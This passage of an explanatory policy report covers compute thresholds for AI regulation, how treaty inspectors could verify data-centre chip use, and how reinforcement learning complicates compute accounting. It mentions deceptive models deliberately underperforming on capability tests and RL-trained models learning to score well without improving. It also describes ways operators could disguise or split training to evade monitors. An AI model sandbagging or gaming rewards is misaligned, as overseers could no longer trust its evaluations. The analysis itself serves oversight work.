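A compute threshold lets a regulator act before a run begins. Frontier runs cost millions of dollars, so companies plan them carefully. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main run begins, a developer can be reasonably sure that it will cross a threshold. They suggest an even earlier notice, three to four weeks ahead, when the company commits its chips. A regulator can use that time to ask questions or, under a treaty, refuse permission. A developer is also unlikely to cross a compute threshold by accident, whereas it could unexpectedly train a model with a dangerous ability.

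In principle, outsiders can also check the total computation used. A cloud company's records can confirm a declared run, and a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would justify an investigation. Undeclared runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest identifying the customers of large cloud services, keeping a database of big clusters and protecting whistleblowers, but they doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements.

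Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so most universities and small companies stay below a high threshold. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁵ run at about $7 million and a 10²⁶ run at about $70 million in 2024, excluding staff and experiments. As chips have improved, the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so more organisations can afford to cross a fixed threshold.

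Finally, if its training method stays the same, a developer that cuts its training compute to stay below a threshold will generally get a weaker model. If the threshold depended on a benchmark score instead, the developer could lower the score without giving up the ability that the benchmark measures.

### The weak link between compute and danger

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against these rules in her 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Better data or a better training method can produce a stronger model from less computation. It is also unclear how much a model gains from computation used after pre-training, including when it reasons before answering a question.

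The link between compute and danger depends on three relationships: between compute and prediction error, between error and ability, and between ability and danger. More compute lowers a model's log-perplexity, its average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Researchers have measured this relationship closely and call it a scaling law. Lower error usually brings greater ability, but some abilities appear abruptly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Whether they are right may not matter much to a regulator, because a task such as writing a working cyberattack is also close to all-or-nothing.

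The last relationship, between ability and harm, is the least predictable. It depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well society can defend itself. Specialised biology models show that compute can be a poor measure of risk. They generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, and the quality of their data matters much more. A general threshold would miss nearly all of them, and one low enough to catch them would cover many developers.

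Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they object that Hooker overlooks the purpose of existing thresholds, which is only to filter for models worth examining. They argue that every alternative is worse at this. Capability tests are slow and disputed, and they require a trained model. A company or a deceptive model could also deliberately underperform on them. Estimates of risk rely heavily on expert judgement because there is little historical data.

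This reply supports the EU's threshold better than MIRI's, because under a ban a regulator can never test the model and find it harmless. MIRI argues instead that waiting for the test could be fatal. Its researchers say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly if anyone could reliably predict them before training. Someone who thinks a single mistake could end in human extinction may accept many unnecessary bans to avoid it, while someone who thinks society would have time to respond will see those bans as a heavy loss.

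### What to include in the total

Regulators must decide which computation to count. A recital in the EU act, a passage that helps to interpret the act's rules, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training data produced by an AI model. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added about 1 per cent in 2024 and developers repeat it many times. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, with a few exceptions. They would leave out abandoned experiments and most synthetic data. They exclude the data because developers can reuse it for other models and an auditor often can't tell where it came from, but they acknowledge that the recital suggests counting it.

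Training computation is harder to count when developers combine models. If a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and merges them into a mixture of experts, the result could be counted as 10²⁶ FLOP, the sum of all ten, or as 10²⁵, the figure for one. Erben and colleagues recommend using the figure for the largest component, because merging tends to combine existing abilities and does not necessarily create new ones. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

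The effect of a limit can also depend on how an operation is defined. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and some experimental models replace most multiplications with very simple one-bit operations. Erben and colleagues calculate from energy use that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. The 400-billion-parameter example would then drop from 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 9.6 × 10²³, just under the threshold for MIRI's prohibition. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by counting the higher of two figures, the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic.

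Resolving most of these disputes either way would change a total by much less than the tenfold gap between the EU and California thresholds. They matter more to a company near a threshold, which has a reason to choose whichever design counts as less computation. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition will encourage designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose, so the rules would need frequent revision.

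### How algorithmic progress erodes a fixed cap

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that lower the compute needed for a given capability. It is the most serious problem for a permanent cap, because the limit stays the same while the models that can be trained under it become more capable.

The threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. If that rate continues and the cap stays fixed, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years into the treaty would match one that would have needed 81 times as much compute (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), or 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the start. It would match the 400-billion-parameter example after little more than three years.

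The true rate is uncertain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. Ho's team based its estimate on the log-perplexity of 231 language models, which captures little of the effect of newer methods that improve a model after pre-training. MIRI says more recent data suggest a rate much faster than threefold a year. The table shows how much depends on the rate, and its tenfold figure is only an illustration.

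| Time since the cap began | Equivalent of a 10²⁴ run at 2.5-fold a year | At threefold a year | At tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 4 years | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ |

Progress can also be sudden. Ho's team estimated that the Transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could undermine a cap before regulators had time to respond.

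Holding capabilities steady would require lowering the cap as training methods improve. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Even if both countries approved every change, the cap would soon be too low to enforce. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years, and sixteen H100s outside any monitored facility could complete a run of that size in nine days.

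The draft treaty's compute cap depends on its restrictions on research and its list of approved methods for monitored runs. If research continued at the historical rate, then in a little over four years a run too small to need approval could produce a model as capable as one trained at the treaty's original prohibition threshold. Inspectors would not see the code for those smaller runs, so the list of approved methods would give no protection there.

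Regulators could also try to measure "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. A model trained with half as much compute as an older one, using methods twice as efficient, would count the same as the older one. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now. Researchers have not agreed on how to make the adjustment, and a regulator would need a finished model and confidential details of the company's methods. Effective compute would therefore lack two of the main advantages of raw compute, which developers know in advance and outsiders can check.

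Efficiency gains are less of a problem for a compute threshold meant to identify the most advanced models, because developers have generally used them to build better models, not to spend less on computation. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a regulator would have to keep raising the threshold to select only the leaders. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known run, for example at one-tenth of that run's compute. They warn that leading companies could influence a threshold tied to the largest run by choosing what to disclose.

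A rising threshold would let older capabilities spread to developers below it. Heim and Koessler think this may be acceptable if society learns to handle those capabilities, for example by using AI to fix software weaknesses that AI helps attackers find. MIRI's treaty can't rely on such adaptation, because its purpose is to stop anyone from building a superintelligence even once.

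## Checking what a data centre's chips are doing

A compute cap works only if someone can tell when a training run has crossed it. A chip register is little help. An inspector can use it to confirm where chips are, but not whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, because the same chips can do both. Chip-use verification refers to methods for establishing what kind of work a set of chips is doing.

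Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, but they differ in how chips exchange data. In a large training run, thousands of chips synchronise their work and continually share updates to the model's parameters. In inference, a few dozen to a few hundred chips can answer a request without exchanging much data with the rest. Many verification methods try to detect this difference. It is less pronounced in reinforcement learning, because much of the work is running the model to generate attempts.

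Two surveys cover most of the methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated dozens of techniques by feasibility. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, asked how to combine them. Both assume that the inspected party may be a state determined to hide a violation.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

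The basic approach, which the surveys call compute accounting, is to add up all the computation the chips could have done and subtract what inspectors have confirmed as permitted. The operator passes if too little is left for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (about half an H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers), would provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirmed permitted uses for 95 per cent of that time, the other 3.6 million chip-hours could still supply 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 13 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP that month, inspectors would have to account for 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

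Even an honest operator would struggle to reach 99.6 per cent. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP in theory may take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. Inspectors would need to know that the extra operations were repetition and not a separate run.

The methods differ in how much they expose and how soon inspectors could use them. In the table, the estimate for whistleblowers and interviews comes from Baker and colleagues, and the others come from Scher and Thiergart in November 2024.

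| Method | What the inspected party exposes | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who read code | Code, model design and possibly weights | Little development needed |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Code, data and weights, inside a trusted facility | 1 to 5 years |
| Comparing power use with a recorded baseline | Code, while inspectors record the baseline | Under 2 years |
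| Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips | Network layout, but no code | Under 1 year |
| Secure processors that report on a chip | In principle, only whether the chip complied | 2 to 5 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know, within agreed limits | Ready |

Some of these estimates look optimistic. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who supports a verified pause, told Nautilus in autumn 2026 that the tools were still in development and would probably take some time to become solid.

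### Reading the code and repeating the work

Inspectors can sit in the data centre, read the code and watch what the operator runs. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. A large facility runs too many jobs for inspectors to read all the code, so AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends starting with the jobs that use the most compute.

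The drawback of letting inspectors read a country's code is that it could expose secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government might one day guard its model weights and designs as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. In their view, a country can join an agreement now if it allows inspectors this access, but otherwise has to wait for better monitoring technology.

Re-running samples of declared work is meant to give inspectors the same information without letting them take it away. The operator keeps a log of each training run, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. The inspectors choose two checkpoints, load the earlier one on separate computers, repeat the declared steps and compare the result with the later one. A match is good evidence that the declared training took place.

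Checking the log requires repeating only a small part of the run. If 5 per cent of the logged stretches were false, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 1 per cent were false, the sample would have to be about 300 to give the same chance.

The re-run would take place in a small data centre that both sides trust, and only the verdict would leave the building. Baker and colleagues say that such sites still have to be built, and that tests for detecting deceptive logs still have to be developed. Because the log contains everything about a run, inspectors could also check it against other rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes reviews of training methods and data for agreements that restrict research. But a perfect match in the re-run proves only that the declared work happened. To learn whether the chips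 did anything else, inspectors need measurements that don't depend on the log.

### Measuring power and network traffic

In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange updates, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Inference for many customers has no such pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times. A power meter can detect this difference without access to any code.

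Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea for a meter on a facility's main supply. In simulations, their method needed only two readings a second to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Of the eight ways of disguising a run that they tested, the most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 per cent of such runs.

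In small-scale training, disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. Scher and Thiergart had worried in 2024 that a state could fool this kind of measurement by accepting training that was perhaps 20 per cent slower. The newer figures are more encouraging for inspectors, but Kimpson and colleagues generated their power data with a model and have not tested the method at a real facility. Their meter detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

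Measurements closer to the chip give more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy using a probe on a chip's power supply, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent with readings from the chip itself. Both methods learned from examples of training, and did much worse on some disguised training that was not among those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports these results and tests an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. Inspectors record the chip's power signature during permitted work and later investigate anything that looks different, so they don't need to guess in advance what a disguised run would look like.

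Kimpson recorded the electrical current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. A detector that looked for signs of training in the current flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

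At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause. The test model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a trillion-parameter model, so nobody yet knows how well the result applies to a frontier cluster.

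The method also depends on a good recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left out a permitted activity, the detector usually raised constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious. If the recording included training, however, the detector could miss violations without warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector on known training work.

Network taps would reveal more than power meters do. They copy the data that chips send each other, so that inspectors can check it against the declared work. This data can contain valuable secrets, so both sides would have to vet the taps and analyse the data in a trusted facility. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware beside each chip.

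Inspectors could restrict the network instead of watching it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. A 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes, while a full set of training updates for a trillion-parameter model is two terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A slow connection can carry the answers but not the updates, at least with ordinary training methods. Inspectors could confirm the wiring through visits and cameras, without seeing any code or accounting for every chip-hour. The limit would also obstruct some harmless uses, such as generating video, and would become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication.

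### Signed reports from the chip

A chip could also record its own activity. Many processors already have secure boot, which restricts them to approved system software. That software could record which code and data the chip used, and sign the record with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on encrypted data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined for confidential safety tests.

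This would give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work while exposing very little, if the chip is secure. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's equivalent technologies in 2024, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. Designers can't repair most hardware flaws after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips. The United States and China would also each have to trust chips that the other might have designed or tampered with.

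A separate security processor beside each AI chip, sealed with it in a tamper-proof box, would avoid some of these problems, because engineers could build it for security without changing the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready to install on existing chips in under two years. Besides reporting on a chip's work, the processor could block forbidden work, but whoever controlled it could then switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

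### People who know about the project

Large training projects employ many people, any of whom might disclose a violation. Governments could protect and reward staff who report violations through a confidential channel. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately and compare their accounts. These methods need no new technology and can cover every kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. A narrow definition of what staff may report would protect trade secrets.

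It is hard to say how well this would work. Baker and colleagues say it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a repressive state can threaten employees and their families. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's consent, but other countries may find that evidence hard to check.

### Why proposals combine several methods

Each of these methods has a different weakness. Re-running can't reveal undeclared work, one regular load can look like another on a power meter, and a whistleblower may never come forward. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent checks each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, the chance of all three missing it would be 2.7 per cent. The figure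 would be higher if one weakness affected several checks, for example because the same government controlled the building, the power supply and the staff.

The layers would also be ready at different times. Baker and colleagues expect the technical ones to remain vulnerable until researchers have built and attacked prototypes, so an agreement signed soon would depend mainly on inspectors and staff. Koopmanschap and Barten point to a reliable fallback, which is to switch the chips off and monitor that they stay off. Inspectors can check this easily, but the owner loses all the income from them.

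### How fast detection has to be

Breakout time is how long an actor who openly abandons a restriction would need to build the prohibited system. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond.

Dividing the size of an AI training run by the combined speed of the available chips gives a rough estimate of how long the run would take. If 100,000 chips each perform an effective 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform 10²⁰. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes a million seconds, or about 12 days.

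| Chips available | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

Within those 12 days, other countries would have to notice the run, rule out a false alarm, agree on a response and carry it out. A power meter that needs a day of data would leave 11 days for the other steps, while a monthly inspection might come too late. Chip lists that governments update every 90 days, as in the draft treaty, could not provide the warning. Sanctions would have little effect in 12 days, so governments would need to agree on their response in advance.

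An actor who cheats would probably use fewer chips to avoid attention. With a tenth of the chips, the same work would take ten times as long, which would give inspectors more time to detect it but a weaker signal.

Breakout time also depends on how much compute the dangerous system needs. Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. At the speed in the example, that is at least 10²⁷ FLOP. If only a system well beyond Astra would be dangerous, breakout from today's frontier would take months. If better methods cut the necessary compute threefold a year, a 12-day breakout would shrink to 4 days after one year and just over a day after two.

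Having more chips also lets a country advance faster if it breaks an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this point to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Even if both countries complied fully, their stocks of chips would keep growing, so a country that decided to cheat in 2039 could advance faster than in 2035. Better inspections alone can't prevent this, so an agreement that is meant to last has to limit the hardware as well.

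### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but leave out or restrict operations that training needs. Designers could also limit the new chips to approved models. Governments would register the existing training-capable chips, monitor them with the methods described above, and retire them as replacements arrived.

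The approach would shift much of the checking from data centres to chip designs and factories, where inspectors would have far less to examine. It would also lengthen breakout time. In the example, breakout time would rise from 12 days to 116 if countries retired nine-tenths of their training-capable chips.

Some chips of this kind already exist. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the HC1 from the Toronto start-up Taalas has the weights of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model etched permanently into the silicon. It generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, and can't run any other model. A frontier model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 such chips, going by parameter count alone. Buyers have had little reason to want a chip that becomes obsolete with the next model, but a pause would remove that problem. Other inference chips are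 less secure for this purpose because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, owners could adapt some of them for training. They estimated in 2024 that inference chips designed to be unsuitable for training would take one to four years to develop.

The working paper envisages a pause of about ten years. Three of its authors, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, defended the idea in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. They say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

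That condition would be hard to meet. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, as it has historically, it would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. A training run that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would then need 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could complete in 12 days. Progress should slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but it would have to slow a great deal for the pause to last that long.

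Mint concedes several other difficulties. Countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Science would also lose some of its computing power, so Mint suggests internationally governed "preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips openly. The companies that own the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

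Smaller developers had already objected to earlier calls for a slowdown, saying it could create a monopoly. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he said that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. That advantage would last much longer in a ten-year pause than in a brief one.

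The plan also needs both the United States and China to want a pause, and neither government has agreed to one. It does not require the two to trust each other, only that each would stop if it could verify that the other had. Its supporters argue that a country tempted to cheat would weigh a short-term gain against years of losses after the agreement collapsed. Sceptics doubt that treaties restrain states in this way. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits mainly American military protection with stopping others. Supporters can cite the same number in favour of treaties, because President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s.

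Inference-only chips would not limit what people do with models that already exist. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats inference on today's systems as acceptable under a training ban, but says that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor inference too. That would mean monitoring even small clusters if they could run the model.

### How much certainty is enough

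No combination of methods will detect every violation, so governments have to decide what chance of missing one they can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision when they were negotiating over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions but could not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. They first asked for about 20 visits a year, and by early 1963 had come down to seven. The Soviet Union, which suspected that the inspectors would be spies, offered two or three.

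Better seismographs helped the Americans reduce the number of visits they demanded, but scientists could not settle whether three or seven were enough, because that depended on how much harm a few secret tests would do, how much risk of discovery would deter them, and how much spying the Soviet Union would tolerate. The two sides never agreed on a number. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations from outside. Underground tests stayed legal, and both superpowers carried out hundreds more.

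Countries negotiating an AI agreement would bargain in the same way over how often inspectors may visit, how much code they may read and how many alarms they may investigate. The 87 per cent daily detection rate in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation might satisfy a government that mainly wants to stop a rival gaining a commercial lead, since most cheats would expect to be caught. MIRI fears that a single violation could be fatal, so it would want a much higher rate and would have to persuade countries to accept the more intrusive inspections needed to achieve it.

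## Reinforcement learning: how it works and how visible it is

Most methods for checking a data centre are designed to detect a large run in which thousands of tightly connected chips update a model together. Pre-training fits that description well, but reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on for much of what their models can do, fits it only partly. Reinforcement learning also creates a new accounting problem for compute thresholds, because most of the computation can go into generating text that the model never trains on.

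### How a run works

A run starts from a model that has finished pre-training and usually some fine-tuning. The developer assembles a large collection of tasks, each with an environment, which is the software the model works in and some means of scoring the result. For a maths problem, the environment may be just the question and the correct answer. For a programming task, it could be a copy of a company's code with a set of tests. The training software then repeats the same steps, often thousands of times:

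1. It draws a batch of tasks and gives them to the current version of the model.
2. The model makes several attempts at each task. Each attempt is called a rollout, and includes any reasoning the model writes before its answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
3. A program or another AI model scores each attempt.
4. The software adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.
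5. The updated model makes new attempts.

Suppose the model tries a maths problem 16 times and gets it right four times. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In one common method, the size and direction of each adjustment depend on how far an attempt is from that average:

weight of an attempt = its score − the average score for the same task

Each correct attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers can discard these attempts, which is one reason a model may train on only a small part of the text it generates.

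Reinforcement learning gets less information from each token than pre-training does. Pre-training measures an error at every token, whereas a reinforcement learning rollout thousands of tokens long may receive only one score. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a lot of generated text.

### Preferences, checkable answers and long tasks

Chatbot developers first used reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to give answers people like. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model can then score millions of attempts without further human ratings. It only approximates human judgement, so the chatbot can learn to score well without giving better answers.

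Some developers train on preferences without the repeated cycle of attempts. Erben and colleagues describe how the research institute AllenAI did this for its Tülu 405B model. AllenAI collected answers from Tülu and a pool of other models, had a capable model such as GPT-4o grade them, and paired useful answers with less useful ones. It then trained Tülu directly on the pairs. Other developers could reuse most of this data, whereas rollouts lose much of their value once the model that produced them changes.

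Training on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a program that tests whether the mathematics is right or the code works. Scoring then takes little compute and is harder to fool, although models still find faults in the tests. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that models trained on many such tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning (reported by Barber and Denain in Epoch AI's newsletter).

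Developers also train models on long agent tasks, in which one attempt may include many searches, commands and corrections. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for legal and news research, describes one such system. A planner splits a question into topics and sends each to a separate worker, which searches databases within a fixed budget. The planner can order more research before a third component writes the report. No program can definitively check such a report, so scoring depends on other models and on narrower rewards, such as one for citations.

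Building environments for these tasks has become a large expense. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

### How much compute it uses and how much it adds

Few developers publish how they divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, one of the better-documented cases, used about 20 per cent of its training compute on post-training in early 2025. Erben and colleagues, who cite this estimate, admit that they would probably not have expected such a large share a year earlier.

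Some developers have since gone much further. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding-software company Cursor disclosed that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model. Cursor specialises in programming, where answers are easy to check, so the share of compute it used for post-training may not be typical of general-purpose models.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Frontier models can be more than a thousand times larger, so the exact figures may not carry over. Results changed little when the share was somewhat above or below the best one. If that also holds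 at the frontier, a developer could avoid a rule that counted compute from only one stage by moving some of it to the other, with little loss in performance.

Reinforcement learning also takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed during pre-training and at no more than 20 per cent during reinforcement learning. If the rates were 25 and 10 per cent, reinforcement learning that used 20 per cent of the FLOP would take 38 per cent of the chip time.

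The final runs are only part of the cost of development. Denain and Wu estimate that they accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and, over roughly the following year, for 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Even a careful count of the final run therefore leaves out the experiments from which the developer learned how to do it.

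Evidence on how much capability reinforcement learning adds is mostly indirect. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how leading developers turned from scaling up pre-training to using large amounts of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had increased pre-training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute the major capability gains of the preceding months to the extra computation used for reinforcement learning.

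These are informed judgements by outside observers, and nobody has published a clear breakdown of how much each of the two stages contributes to frontier progress. Such a breakdown may not be possible, because reinforcement learning works best on a model that already succeeds at some of the tasks. Erben and colleagues describe sufficient pre-training as a necessary foundation. Developers are also still pre-training new models. Anthropic, for example, plans to pre-train one in January 2027.

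### Why outsiders find it harder to see

A chip generating rollouts is doing inference, so it needs to exchange little data with chips outside its own small group. The cluster that updates the parameters has to send these groups new versions of the model, and they send back finished attempts and scores.

A developer could generate rollouts at several distant sites and keep one tightly connected cluster for the updates, because the sites would exchange relatively little data. A model with 10¹¹ parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A new copy can be sent in 64 seconds over a connection of 25 gigabits a second, the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats linked machines as one cluster. At about four bytes a token, 10¹¹ tokens of rollouts come to only 400 gigabytes over the whole run. Some rollouts would come from a slightly outdated version of the model,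 which can make training less stable, so there is a limit to how slow the connections can be.

Attempts at one of the outlying sites would start and finish at different times, so power meter readings there would look much like those from customer requests. An inspector who had established that the site was doing inference would still not know whether the output was going to customers or into training. It might be going to both, if a company scored its customers' sessions and trained on them.

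The inference-only chips that the "hardwired pause" relies on would not fully solve this problem. A chip with one model etched into it could not load the updated parameters, but a more flexible inference chip could generate rollouts for a smaller cluster of training-capable chips. The pause would still limit reinforcement learning, because the updates would have to run on the scarcer training-capable chips.

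Reinforcement learning is also harder to predict. Before pre-training, a developer knows roughly how many tokens the model will process. In reinforcement learning, attempts often get longer as the model learns to reason more, and the share worth keeping changes. The developer can also add tasks and resume training at any time.

### Do rollouts count?

Suppose a model with 10¹¹ active parameters generates 10¹¹ tokens of rollouts and trains on a tenth of them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6:

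rollouts = 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²² FLOP

updates = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The draft treaty requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Whether this run needs approval depends on what an auditor includes:

| What the auditor counts | Total | Above 10²² FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 6 × 10²¹ | No |
| Updates and the rollouts used in training | 8 × 10²¹ | No |
| Updates and all rollouts | 2.6 × 10²² | Yes |

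Whether rollouts or updates use more compute depends on how much of the generated output is discarded. If a model trains on a fraction *f* of the tokens it generates, rollouts use 1/(3*f*) times as much compute as updates. That is a third as much if the model trains on everything, and more than three times as much if it trains on a tenth.

The same problem arises at higher thresholds. If a model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train and then underwent reinforcement learning a thousand times larger than in the example, its total would be 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP counting only the updates and 1.06 × 10²⁶ with all rollouts included. It would cross California's threshold of 10²⁶ only if the rollouts counted.

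Erben and colleagues argue for counting them, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on it took only 10¹¹. Counting only the updates would have left out more than 99 per cent of the computation. They would count the games because the program's current state determined which moves it played, and because the games would have been much less useful for training a different model. The rollouts in the example also meet both criteria. Most of the preference data for Tülu does not, since other models could reuse it.

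### How existing rules and the draft treaty count it

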